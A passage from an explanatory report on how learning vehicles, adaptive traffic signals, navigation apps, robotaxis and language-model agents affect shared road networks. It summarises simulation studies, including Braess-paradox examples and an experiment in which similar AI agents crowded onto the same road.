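A broader test had less encouraging results. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with 29 real road networks and reported results for three: St. Arnoult and Provins in the Paris region, and Ingolstadt in Germany. Each driver could choose from four routes. After the human drivers' route choices had settled, 40 percent of the drivers were replaced by learning vehicles, which trained for 6,000 simulated days and then stopped learning for a 100-day test. The table gives average trip times in minutes, using the best of three runs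 for each of the four algorithms.

| Network | Drivers | All drivers before | Learning vehicles, best to worst algorithm | Vehicles on the fastest empty-road route | Vehicles on random routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult | 222 | 3.15 | 3.12–3.49 | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| Provins | 523 | 2.80 | 2.92–3.14 | 2.76 | 3.04 |
| Ingolstadt | 1,035 | 4.21 | 4.55–4.81 | 4.37 | 4.81 |

Only QMIX in St. Arnoult beat the earlier human average, and only in two of its three runs. Training it for 20,000 days brought no improvement. In every network, vehicles did better by following a fixed rule: take the route that would be fastest on empty roads. This rule also did better than the learning algorithms in St. Arnoult when there were no human drivers, so human drivers were not the main obstacle.

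Across all drivers, trips in the test were 2 to 6 percent longer than before the learning vehicles arrived. The vehicles had stopped learning by then, so training them in a simulator would not have prevented this. But a sensible company would not release vehicles that did worse than such a simple rule in its own tests. The rule's success also suggests that these short trips met little congestion, so they may be weak evidence about a crowded city.

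Akman and colleagues conclude that human drivers lost time in every case, but the evidence is mixed. In Ingolstadt, human trips averaged about 4.2 minutes in the test, almost the same as the earlier average for all drivers. In St. Arnoult, they averaged about 3.25 minutes whichever method the vehicles used, even random choice. The earlier average of 3.15 minutes includes drivers who were later replaced by learning vehicles, so the remaining humans may have had longer trips to begin with. A separate measure comparing drivers with their own earlier trips does show that humans lost time during training.

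Learning vehicles performed better in a later study. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* that selfish learning vehicles in Ingolstadt and Provins ended up with shorter average trips than human drivers. One likely reason is that these vehicles received an estimate of the current travel time on each route, whereas those in the benchmark knew only which routes earlier vehicles had chosen. Better learning had removed most of the vehicles' own losses, but an ordinary externality remained. In Ingolstadt, when 40 percent of vehicles were selfish learners, they lengthened other people's trips by 1.7 percent.

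### Traffic signals that learn

Simulators model queues better than route choice, so a city can train traffic signals in simulation before installing them. Signals that are learning still affect one another through the cars they release.

*A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos, 2025) compares ordinary actuated traffic signals with several kinds of learning signals on a simulated grid with 21 signals. In one version, each signal learned independently to shorten its own queues. In the others, all the signals in a region trained one shared controller. One of these shared versions used only local queues, one added the neighbouring junctions, and one added conditions across the whole region, including spillback. All the learning signals were trained on steady traffic and then tested in five-hour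 runs with a peak in demand.

| Average wait per car, seconds | Independent | Shared, local queues | Shared, neighbours | Shared, whole region | Actuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lighter traffic patterns | 36–45 | 32–43 | 28–38 | 38–47 | 34–50 |
| 13,500 cars, bell-shaped peak | 68 | 72 | 68 | 66 | 75 |
| 18,000 cars | 67 | 73 | 68 | 65 | 76 |
| 19,800 cars | 400 | 94 | 95 | 76 | 91 |

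In lighter traffic, average waits were two to three seconds shorter with independent signals than with signals that had region-wide information. At 18,000 cars, they were less than two seconds longer. With 10 percent more cars, the average wait rose to 400 seconds with independent signals, compared with 76 seconds with region-wide information. The wait with independent signals had a standard deviation of 214 seconds across the ten test runs, so the network probably jammed in some runs but not in others.

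This is degradation as well as inefficiency, because the actuated signals kept the average wait at 91 seconds in the same traffic. Rezaali and colleagues write that every learning method consistently outperformed the actuated signals, but in their own results the actuated signals beat three of the four learning methods in the heaviest traffic, and also beat the independent signals in one of the lighter patterns.

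A lack of information about the rest of the network can't fully explain the collapse. The shared controllers with local queues had the same information and the same reward as the independent signals, yet their average wait was 94 seconds. They differed in learning from the combined experience of all the junctions in their region. An independent signal learns only from its own experience, which may include few examples of severe congestion. In the two other heavy patterns, however, a separate controller for each junction worked better than a shared one.

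*CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested traffic signals that account for their neighbours' traffic and, during training, their neighbours' actions. The simulations used road layouts and traffic data from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. The table gives average travel times in seconds for the heaviest traffic in each city. MPLight and SocialLight are earlier learning methods. MPLight rewards each signal for reducing pressure, and SocialLight estimates how much each signal contributes to traffic flow in its neighbourhood.

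| Network | Fixed timing | Max-pressure | MPLight | SocialLight | CoordLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, 12 junctions | 346 | 274 | 301 | 218 | 199 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 359 | 349 | 282 | 289 | 251 |
| New York, 196 junctions | 1,660 | 1,536 | 1,597 | 1,107 | 1,039 |

All the learning methods beat fixed timing, but learning didn't always beat a good local rule. MPLight was slower than the max-pressure rule in five of the seven traffic patterns tested. The New York figures probably understate the delays, because the simulation lasted an hour and counted every unfinished trip as ending then.

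Zhang and colleagues also compared CoordLight with a purely independent learner on the heavier Hangzhou traffic, and report that CoordLight had shorter queues and faster trips. But the independent learner also had a simpler neural network, without the components that track changes over time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from attention to neighbours.

*Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (Song, Eder and colleagues, 2026) found that independent learners came much closer to central control. The study simulated three junctions along a main road, where every car drove straight ahead and each signal could change every 17 seconds. Travel times were lowest under a central controller that observed all three junctions, but they were only slightly longer under independent controllers that had just local information. A third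 version, in which the junctions shared one learned rule, did worse as traffic on the main road increased, because the middle junction needed different behaviour from the outer ones.

All three versions stayed stable over a much wider range of traffic than max-pressure control, even though they had trained at only one level of demand. The max-pressure guarantee leaves out the time lost when signals change, so this result doesn't contradict it.

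Song and colleagues then copied the shared rule to 13 junctions in a row. Each hour, 800 cars entered the main road, all in the same direction, and 100 entered from each side-street approach. With a single junction, about 93 percent of main-road cars passed without stopping. If each of the 13 junctions had independently let cars through at that rate, about 39 percent (0.93¹³) would have driven the whole road without stopping. With junctions 700 metres apart, 57 percent did. The signals could not coordinate directly, but each released cars in groups, and the next signal responded to those groups as they arrived.

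These green waves are evidence that local signals can work well together, but not that they can do so while all of them are learning. The researchers took the rule from the three-junction network and copied it after it had stopped changing. Traffic on the main road also flowed only one way, so the instability that Lämmer and Helbing found between junctions that feed each other could not occur.

### Where independence fails

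In *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that independent learning can match central control unless there is spillback, in which case the signals have to learn together. Their proof assumes that without spillback, junctions don't affect each other. The total reward is then a sum of separate local rewards, so each signal can maximize its own part. They recommend a method that switches between independent and joint learning, but test it on only two junctions.

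The proof's assumption is too strong, although spillback does matter. Cars released at one light reach the next even when the road between them has plenty of room, and the green waves depend on this. Lämmer and Helbing's pair of junctions also became unstable in a model where queues never blocked an intersection. Independent learning can therefore fall short without spillback, though the loss may be small in light traffic.

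How close traffic is to the network's limit seems to matter more than the number of signals. Song and colleagues compared travel times only at levels of demand that all their learned controllers could handle. Independent control also looked good in that range on the 21-signal grid. An average over ordinary traffic would not have shown the trouble that 10 percent more cars would cause.

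## What happens when only some vehicles or intersections are automated

Cities replace traffic signals a few at a time, and automated cars share the road with human drivers. A trial at 10 percent adoption may not predict the result at 100 percent, because each new automated car or signal doesn't improve traffic by the same amount. Some benefits appear with the first few adopters, as with the wave-smoothing car near Nashville, and others appear only when nearly everyone has switched. Traffic can also improve at first and then get worse, because the adopters crowd onto the same roads.

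### Road capacity and the automated share

A lane's capacity depends on the headway, the time between one car and the next. Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018), in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, model a road on which human drivers and automated cars keep different distances. Expressed in seconds, with h for the human headway, H for the automated one and a for the automated share of cars, their formula gives an hourly capacity of

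3,600 / (a × H + (1 − a) × h)

This assumes that an automated car can follow any other car at the headway H. Some systems may manage a short headway only behind another automated car, for instance because the two have to communicate. If the cars are mixed at random, the chance that a car and the one ahead are both automated is a², so capacity becomes

3,600 / (a² × H + (1 − a²) × h)

Suppose human drivers keep 1.8 seconds and automated cars can halve that.

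| Automated share | Cars per hour, short headway behind any car | Cars per hour, short headway only behind automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 25% | 2,286 | 2,065 |
| 50% | 2,667 | 2,286 |
| 75% | 3,200 | 2,783 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 |

If short headways require two automated cars in a row, most of the gain in capacity comes late. The first quarter of drivers to switch adds 65 cars an hour, and the last quarter adds more than 1,200. A city that measured capacity when few cars were automated would find almost no gain. If automated cars sought each other out and drove in groups, capacity would be higher, between the values in the two columns.

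The formulas also allow H to be longer than h, in which case every additional automated car reduces capacity. With an automated headway of 2.4 seconds, a lane would carry 1,714 cars an hour when half the cars are automated and 1,500 when all are. Today's cruise control may be closer to this case. In the Hungarian tests, only the shortest gap setting matched the flow of human drivers, and only until a car braked.

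### How more automated cars can lengthen trips

Trips can get longer even when automated cars need less space. Mehr and Horowitz (2019) show this in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* using Braess's network, where a connection between two routes gives drivers a reason to use both narrow roads.

Suppose 6,000 cars use the network. A narrow road takes 10 minutes for every thousand cars on it, and a wide road takes 50 minutes plus one minute per thousand cars. The connection takes 10 minutes, plus 50 minutes per thousand human-driven cars and one minute per thousand automated cars. If every car is human-driven, the connection congests so easily that only 234 cars use it, and every trip takes 84.1 minutes.

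Now 600 of the cars become automated, and all 600 take the connection. They barely slow traffic there, so 164 human drivers still take it too. The narrow roads at either end carry more traffic, and every trip takes 86.4 minutes. Total travel time rises from 504,300 to 518,600 minutes. With the capacity that Mehr and Horowitz print for the connection, the rise would be smaller, from 90.8 to 91.2 minutes a trip, but the figures used here reproduce the totals they report.

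This is only one possible outcome, because all routes take equally long at equilibrium. No driver has a reason to prefer one, so the model doesn't determine which cars use the connection.

| Automated share | Minutes per trip if automated cars fill the connection | Minutes per trip if human drivers fill it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 10% | 86.4 | 84.1 |
| 20% | 88.8 | 84.1 |
| One third | 92.0 | 84.1 |
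| 100% | 92.0 | 92.0 |

The harm reaches its full extent once a third of cars are automated in the left column, but doesn't appear until almost all of them are in the right column. A city could therefore see no effect for years and still end up with trips eight minutes longer than before.

In another version of the example, automated cars use every road more efficiently, which also raises the capacity of the narrow and wide roads by about a tenth. With full automation, trips take about 90 minutes, which is still six minutes longer than with human drivers alone.

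Mehr and Horowitz prove that automation cannot increase total delay if everyone travels between the same two places and it raises the capacity of every road by the same proportion. If an automated car takes up half the space of a human-driven one on every road, replacing 1,000 human drivers has the same effect on congestion as removing 500 cars. With a single origin and destination, less traffic never makes trips slower. The example doesn't meet the condition because the connection benefits far more from automation than the other roads do.

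When drivers have different origins and destinations, automation can increase total delay even if it benefits all roads equally. Suppose 1,700 people drive from A to B, 9,000 from B to C, and 2,000 from A to C. The roads from A to B and from B to C each take one minute per hundred cars. A direct road from A to C takes 90 minutes plus one minute per hundred cars. Only the drivers from A to B, perhaps residents of a rich suburb, buy automated cars, which take up a quarter of the road space of ordinary cars.

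| Trip | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, 1,700 drivers | 18.0 | 9.5 |
| A to C, 2,000 drivers | 109.0 | 104.8 |
| B to C, 9,000 drivers | 91.0 | 95.3 |

The faster road to B draws 425 more A-to-C drivers off the direct road, and they crowd the road from B to C. The adopters halve their travel time, but total travel time rises by 1.4 percent because so many people drive from B to C. For networks in which all roads benefit equally, Mehr and Horowitz prove that automation can raise total delay to at most four-thirds of the original with straight-line delay curves, or 2.15 times the original with fourth-power curves. They have not shown that any network reaches these limits.

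### The wrong cars on the wrong roads

Mixed traffic can also fall further short of the system optimum than ordinary traffic, because it matters which type of car uses which road. Lazar and colleagues give an example with two roads and equal numbers of human-driven and automated cars. One road is a highway, where a human-driven car might take up twice as much space as an automated one. The other is a neighbourhood street, where the reverse might be true because automated cars keep a long gap to protect pedestrians.

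If all the human drivers take the highway and all the automated cars take the street, both roads are as congested as they can be with a thousand cars each. Swapping the two groups would halve everyone's travel time, but a single driver who changed roads would save no time, since both roads are equally slow. The price of anarchy is 2, above the limit of 4/3 for ordinary traffic in which delays increase linearly with the number of cars.

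The limit on the price of anarchy for mixed traffic depends on k, the largest ratio between the space that the two types of car take up on any road. For straight-line delays, Lazar and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most 4k/3 and, if k is below 4, also at most 4/(4 − k). At k = 2 the lower limit is 2, and the example reaches it. With fourth-power delay curves and k = 2, the same two roads give a price of anarchy of 16, and the proven limit is about 34. If k can be any size, there is no limit. Lazar and colleagues consider values of k from 1 to 4 realistic.

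The largest losses occur only when automated cars take up more space than human-driven cars on some roads and less on others. If they never take up more, the losses in Lazar and colleagues' examples are smaller. One example, with k = 4 and delays that rise linearly with traffic, has a price of anarchy of 1.8.

Cars that take up less space improve the best achievable result, so an equilibrium can fall further short of it without any trip getting longer. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean automated cars have slowed anyone down. The bounds show how much a city might gain by directing the two types of car to different roads.

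### Learning vehicles with selfish, social and hostile goals

In these models, every driver looks for the fastest route. Akman and colleagues varied the goals of the automated vehicles in their simulation of Csömör, a small Hungarian town. The simulation had 1,200 drivers, each with three possible routes. After 1,000 simulated days, automated vehicles replaced 377 of the drivers. The vehicles trained for 3,000 days while the remaining human drivers stopped updating their expectations. Both groups then adapted for another 2,000 days. The table compares travel times at the end with those before the automated vehicles arrived.

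| What each learning vehicle tried to do | Learning vehicles | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip (selfish) | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten its own trip and those of other learning vehicles | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and lengthen human trips | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and the average trip (social) | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
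| Shorten the average trip only (altruistic) | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Lengthen human trips only (malicious) | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

Whenever the automated vehicles gave weight to their own travel time, their trips became faster and human drivers' trips became slightly slower on average. Average travel time across all vehicles still fell, so the selfish vehicles imposed an externality on human drivers without degrading the network. The human losses were small and averaged over three runs, and some human drivers had faster trips than before. The simulated humans also chose routes partly at random, so the automated vehicles may have gained simply by taking the better route more consistently.

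The altruistic vehicles were supposed to shorten the average trip, but they made it longer. Human drivers saved a little time, but the vehicles lost more than the drivers saved. A likely reason is that one vehicle's route hardly changes the average trip, so the vehicle learns little from its reward about whether it chose well. A selfish vehicle gets much clearer feedback from its own travel time.

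The malicious vehicles often took a long route that had priority at a junction near the destination, which probably held up drivers on the other roads. They did more damage once the human drivers began to adapt. However, they delayed themselves far more than they delayed the humans, so a company with paying passengers would have little reason to copy them.

The Csömör experiment covers only one adoption rate, about 31 percent. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compared two rates in a simulation of Manhattan. Learning vehicles had faster trips than human drivers at both, but their advantage was smaller at 20 percent than at 12.5 percent. This may be because early adopters find uncrowded routes and later ones have to share them. But the advantage is measured as the ratio of human to automated travel times, so it would also shrink if the humans' trips got faster.

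### Navigation apps and what drivers know

Even without self-driving cars, navigation apps already choose routes for many drivers, and they can make even their own users worse off. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) defines the paradox as a group of drivers having longer trips after learning about more roads. In Braess's original example a city builds a new road, whereas here the road already exists and only some drivers learn about it.

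In one of their examples, scaled here to minutes, 4,250 people drive to the same place. They can take a highway or go through a village, which has two roads in and two roads out.

| Road | Minutes, with n thousand cars |
|---|---|
| Highway | 20n |
| Good road into the village | 10n |
| Poor road into the village | 15 + 20n |
| Narrow road out | 26.7n |
| Wide road out | 40 |

A group of 3,250 drivers knows the highway, the poor road into the village and the narrow road out of it. The other 1,000 drivers know the highway, the good road in and the wide road out. At equilibrium, 2,500 drivers from the large group take the highway, while the other 750 and the entire small group go through the village. Every trip takes 50 minutes.

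Then an app shows the large group the good road into the village. That road takes only 10 minutes, so they stop using the poor road, and more of them leave the highway for the village. The good road becomes crowded, and the small group moves to the highway. Traffic settles with 1,500 drivers from the large group going through the village and everyone else on the highway. Every trip now takes 55 minutes, even for the drivers who use the app. Ignoring the app wouldn't save any of them time, because the poor road is no faster.

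Acemoglu and colleagues also show that the paradox can't occur in a network made of one or more sections joined end to end if, within each section, every route has at least one road that no other route uses. Few real networks are this simple. In any other layout, some set of delay curves produces the paradox, although the result doesn't establish how often real roads have such curves. The paradox is possible in fewer layouts when the change gives all drivers complete information than when it gives one group a little more. Differences in what drivers know don't raise the worst-case price of anarchy.

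In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome to test how the effect of navigation apps changes with the number of users. They estimated demand from recorded trips and used actual route suggestions from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers who followed the app from zero to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points. The other drivers took the fastest route with random errors added to imitate imperfect knowledge.

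In light traffic, more navigation app users usually meant lower carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, the first users reduced emissions, but the benefit often levelled off or shrank as more drivers joined. Emissions in Florence were lowest when 70 to 80 percent of drivers used an app. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22 percent at full adoption, while the reduction from Bing Maps and Mapbox peaked at about 12 percent, when 60 to 70 percent of drivers used them. In Rome, several services raised emissions above the level with no app once enough drivers used them.

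| Service in Rome, heavy traffic | Share of users with the lowest emissions | Increase at high adoption, compared with no app |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 20% | 9.1% |
| Mapbox | 40% | 4.6% |
| Google Maps | 40% | 2.2% |
| TomTom, fastest route | 40% | 0.5% |

The apps concentrated traffic on fewer roads. At full adoption, drivers in Florence used 12 to 14 percent fewer road segments than without an app. Whether this did harm depended on which roads the drivers took. In Florence, the main route had spare room, whereas in Rome the apps sent drivers to roads that were already busy. A test on an artificial grid supports this explanation. Emissions kept falling as routes became more alike when all cars had the same origin and destination, but they levelled off when two streams of traffic had to cross in the middle.

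Competition between apps doesn't solve the problem, because their suggestions overlap by about three quarters on average and a mix of services gave similar results. A TomTom setting designed to save fuel showed the same pattern because it also optimized one trip at a time.

The simulation probably misses an important part of how apps work. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the suggestions reflected typical traffic and could not respond to the queues that the simulated users caused. A live app would send some drivers elsewhere as a road filled up, which might reduce the harm at high adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues instead expect continual adaptation between apps and drivers to make the concentration worse, but their results don't settle this. They also report emissions, which follow congestion only loosely. They cite Google Maps' simulation of its own service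 in Salt Lake City, which found 6.5 percent shorter travel times but only 1.7 percent lower emissions.

### Choosing which signals to automate

A city can choose which traffic signals to automate first. This matters for max-pressure control because every junction that uses it needs equipment to measure queues. Tsitsokas, Kouvelas and Geroliminis (2022), in *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks*, tested partial deployment in a simulation of Barcelona with 565 signalized intersections. They compared fixed timing and max-pressure control at every junction with versions that used max-pressure at only some junctions, chosen either at random or by their traffic conditions.

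Using max-pressure control only at well-chosen junctions worked about as well as using it at all of them, and sometimes better. Unlike the original max-pressure theory, the model included spillback. The control schemes also kept their advantage when demand varied by up to 20 percent from its average, so the choice of junctions didn't depend on an exact forecast.

Adding good controllers could make a network slower. Suppose junction A sends cars along a road to junction B, which can pass ten a minute. The road holds 30 cars, and new arrivals keep about 60 cars waiting at A. A fixed timer at A releases ten cars a minute, so traffic keeps moving. The original max-pressure rule compares the 60 cars at A with the short queue at B and releases 15 a minute. The queue at B grows by five cars a minute, and after six minutes it fills the road and blocks A.

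In this case the city would do better to leave A on its timer. Versions of max-pressure that account for road length would hold cars back sooner, but they still respond only to the next road, and the bottleneck may be several junctions away. Tsitsokas and colleagues point out that local controllers react late to fast-growing congestion because they receive no information about traffic beyond their neighbours.

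The busiest junctions may also be poor candidates. When every approach is full, the queues are about equally long, and max-pressure divides the green time much as a fixed plan would. A junction with 25 cars on one approach and five on another has less traffic, but the controller there can help by giving the longer queue more green time. A city that ranked junctions by traffic volume could therefore spend its money where the new controllers change least. Junctions with uneven queues, upstream of the worst congestion, may be better choices because controllers there can act before the jam forms.

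Tsitsokas and colleagues also tested perimeter control, in which signals at the border of a busy district hold cars back to keep the number inside near the level at which traffic flows best. These signals optimize for the district as a whole, though not necessarily for the wider network. Combining them with max-pressure at other intersections worked better than either method alone at both moderate and high congestion. Max-pressure evens out queues within the district, while perimeter control keeps it from filling up. The two can conflict, because max-pressure may give more green time to a main road leading into the protected district.

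Tsitsokas and colleagues knew of no earlier study of partial max-pressure deployment, so the evidence comes largely from simulations of one city. To choose the right junctions, a city also needs traffic data from all the candidates, although it could collect the data with temporary counts instead of permanent detectors.

### Robotaxis and added traffic

Automated cars can also change the total amount of driving, which most of these experiments hold constant. Waymo runs driverless taxis in California and other states. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, May 2026) analysed the mileage the company reported to California's regulator from August 2023 to December 2025. Its cars drove 86.3 million miles over about 13.8 million trips, but carried a passenger for only 53.6 percent of those miles.

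The share of miles driven with a passenger rose from 36 percent in the first month to between 55 and 57 percent in mid-2025, then stopped improving. As the service grew, empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8. The share of miles driven to pick up passengers fell slowly, probably because a larger fleet usually has a car nearby. The share driven while waiting for a request or moving to another area showed no clear trend.

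Robotaxis can add traffic by driving empty and by attracting people who would otherwise not travel by car. Suppose 100 people each drive themselves three miles, for a total of 300 miles. If they all switch to robotaxis and ride alone, and the cars have a passenger for the same share of their miles as Waymo's average, the cars drive about 560 miles even though nobody travels more. Now suppose the robotaxis never drive empty, but 20 bus passengers also switch to them, each riding three miles alone. The total is 360 miles, and the extra 60 come from new demand. Better dispatching could reduce the extra miles in the first case but not in the second.

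It isn't clear how much of the empty driving is due to poor coordination. Some would remain even with perfect dispatching, because the next passenger isn't always where the last one got out. Abdelhalim explained in an interview for Emily Smith's *Why, Robot* article (2026) that robotaxis also have to spread out from depots, whereas human ride-hailing drivers start from homes across the city. Even so, Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40 percent of the miles driven by human ride-hailing services are empty. Central control alone hasn't solved the problem, since Waymo can direct its whole fleet centrally and its cars still drive empty. A company benefits from keeping empty cars close to its next customers, but the added traffic slows other drivers too.

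Whether these cars degrade traffic depends on how their passengers would otherwise have traveled. Their share of empty miles is about the same as in human ride-hailing, but this empty driving adds a great deal of mileage when the cars replace trips people would have driven themselves. The California data don't include how passengers traveled before or how fast other traffic moved, so they cannot show whether trips on the surrounding streets took longer.

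Estimates of the total effect come mostly from models. A 2026 review by Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average increase of 5.95 percent in vehicle miles (Nordqvist, 2026, *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*). Naz puts the increase at about 5.3 percent for shared automated vehicles and 6.9 percent for others (Lopez, 2026, *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*). The 5.95 percent average combines changes in how people travel, such as new demand, with changes in how vehicles operate, such as empty driving. Nordqvist notes that nobody has measured a nationwide increase of this size.

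Cars already in use provide some evidence of how automation affects demand for driving. UT Austin's *Do Autonomous Driving Features Really Make Roads Safer?* (2022) describes a study in which drivers whose cars had features such as automatic braking reported driving more miles than similar drivers without them. The features may not have caused the extra driving, because people who expect to drive a lot may be more likely to buy them.

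An increase of 5.95 percent is small compared with the possible gains in road capacity. If automated cars could follow any car at half the human headway, they would add enough capacity to absorb the increase once they made up 11 percent of traffic. If they could do so only behind other automated cars, they would need to make up about a third. But if they keep longer gaps than human drivers, they would both add traffic and reduce capacity. Shorter gaps also may not help on the roads where the extra miles are driven. Much robotaxi driving takes place in city centres, where signals and kerb space often limit traffic more than the distance between moving cars does.

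## When similar AI agents react alike to the same information

The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, and many AI agents that work for different people run on the same few language models. Given the same information, such agents often make the same choice, even if nobody has told them to act together. On a shared network this can hurt performance, because the best road or server is usually one that few others have chosen.

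Suppose 50 drivers choose between two identical roads. If each tosses a coin, the split will rarely be more uneven than 32 to 18. If all 50 ask the same program, and it always gives the same answer to the same question, they all end up on one road. Language models fall between these extremes. They pick their words partly at random, so two copies of a model can answer the same prompt differently, but one answer is often much more likely than the others. If each copy has a 96 percent chance of picking the first road, about 48 of the 50 drivers will take it. The copies don't need to communicate or imitate one another for this to happen.

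In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often two players give the same answer. They asked 301 people and 16 language models to name, for example, a city, a colour or a month. Some players could give any valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another player, and some earned one for giving a different answer.

| Task | Two people match | Two copies of one model match | Two different models match |
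|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Models were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. In their written reasoning for the last task, they mostly discussed the need for an obscure answer, so they seem to have understood the problem. But two copies that look for an obscure city may well think of the same one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, reduced the matches, though people still did better. Models that reasoned step by step before answering were better at differing. The tests took place in November 2025, when several of the models, such as GPT-4o, were more than a year old.

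### One added sentence on a two-road commute

Naming cities has no lasting consequences, so a player never learns that an answer was too popular. Drivers do learn this from their travel times. In the two-road game that Ezaki and colleagues published in September 2026, a road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N commuters use it. If p is the share of commuters on one of the roads, the average trip takes

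p × (20 + 80p) + (1 − p) × (20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

minutes. An even split gives 60 minutes, the lowest possible average. No driver can gain by leaving it, so the system optimum is also the user equilibrium and the price of anarchy is 1. Selfish drivers who know the travel times would therefore lose nothing in this game, and any average above 60 minutes comes from a failure to spread out.

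The drivers were 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Every morning, each agent received the rules, its own roads and travel times from the past five days, and a traffic message. The researchers also prompted it to think about how other drivers might react to the same information. They tested four messages in ten runs of 60 days each.

| Daily message | What the agents did | Average trip, minutes |
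|---|---|---|
| No report | Almost all changed roads every day | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | Swung between the roads, less violently | 71 |
| Name of the road that was less crowded | Stayed fairly close to an even split | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it and crowd that road | About 96 percent stayed on the other road | 95 |

Tossing coins would have given an average trip of 60.8 minutes, so the agents did worse than chance with every message. The warning caused degradation relative to the plain tip, adding about 30 minutes to the average trip, but it made almost no difference relative to no report.

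In the two worst results, nearly all agents chose the same road. With no report, about 96 percent chose the road that had been less crowded the day before, so the crowd switched roads each day. With the warning, only about 4 percent chose the less crowded road, so the crowd stayed on the same one. Both shares are 46 percentage points from an even split, which adds about 34 minutes according to the formula.

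The agents were warned of a rush to the emptier road, but it never happened because they acted to avoid it. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have needed 26.4 minutes, almost 69 fewer, so the pattern is not an equilibrium. Drivers in the informational Braess paradox also lose time after learning more, but none of them can avoid the loss by changing roads alone, whereas almost any agent here could have done so at any time.

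The agents didn't correct the mistake with experience. The crowd never dispersed in any of the ten runs with the warning, even when the researchers continued them to day 100. In smaller groups of 20, agents changed roads only 3 percent of the time after a slow trip. Occasionally an agent took the empty road and had a fast trip, but it always went back to the crowded one afterward.

The agents' stated reasons suggest why. In one run with the warning, 89 percent of them mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice, but it is sensible for a single driver to avoid the empty road because the others will go there. This reasoning fails when every driver uses it. Thinking one step further wouldn't necessarily help, because if all the agents concluded that the others would stay put, they would all switch together. The group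 needs some agents to switch and others to stay, which can't happen if they all reason their way to the same conclusion.

The results of a change on day 31 support this account. When the researchers replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times, between 96 and 100 percent of agents took the previously empty road the next morning. This moved the congestion to that road, and the average trip that day still took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then became smaller, and within a few days travel times resembled those of groups that had received this information from the start.

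Warning a few agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where the other agents received yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with no warned agents, 65 with five, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. Unwarned agents tended to choose the emptier road and warned agents avoided it, so a few warned agents roughly offset the others' tendency. A city would need to know both tendencies in advance to use this, and they vary between models.

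### Other models and more reasoning

Given the same tip and warning, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also became less likely to take the emptier road. They followed the tip only about a quarter of the time without the warning, and 13 percent of the time with it. The average trip became just three to five minutes longer, partly because the agents' choices varied less from day to day. No group met the researchers' criteria for being stuck on one road, though three of the five Claude groups came close.

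Reasoning before answering reduced the effect in GPT-5.4 mini but did not remove it. With the warning, trips averaged 70 minutes at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium effort, compared with 91.5 without reasoning. The newer GPT-6 Luna did worse. At its default reasoning setting, its agents crowded onto one road and trips took about 90 minutes, both with the warning and with the plain tip that had kept GPT-5.4 mini's agents close to balance.

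Wording matters too. One paraphrase of the warning had the full effect on GPT-5.4 mini, but another raised travel time only to 83 minutes. Models differed even more sharply in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), where agents on a circle moved forward, moved back or stayed in place after reading a description of the others' positions. GPT agents lined up when the description consisted of numerical summaries but never when it was a histogram. Claude agents did the opposite at the stronger of two interaction settings. A designer therefore can't assume that a message format that keeps one model's agents apart will do the same for another's.

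These experiments probably make agents more likely to react alike than they would be on a real road, because the two roads are identical, all agents in a group use the same model, and the prompt directs their attention to other drivers. The experiments did not include groups that combine several models, so they don't show how much variety is enough to stop agents from crowding onto the same road.

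### People in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people, who played in 12 groups of 20 and earned more for shorter trips. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes when they were given yesterday's travel times and 61.8 minutes when they were given the tip and warning. A group of 20 choosing by coin toss would also average 62.0 minutes. Agent groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

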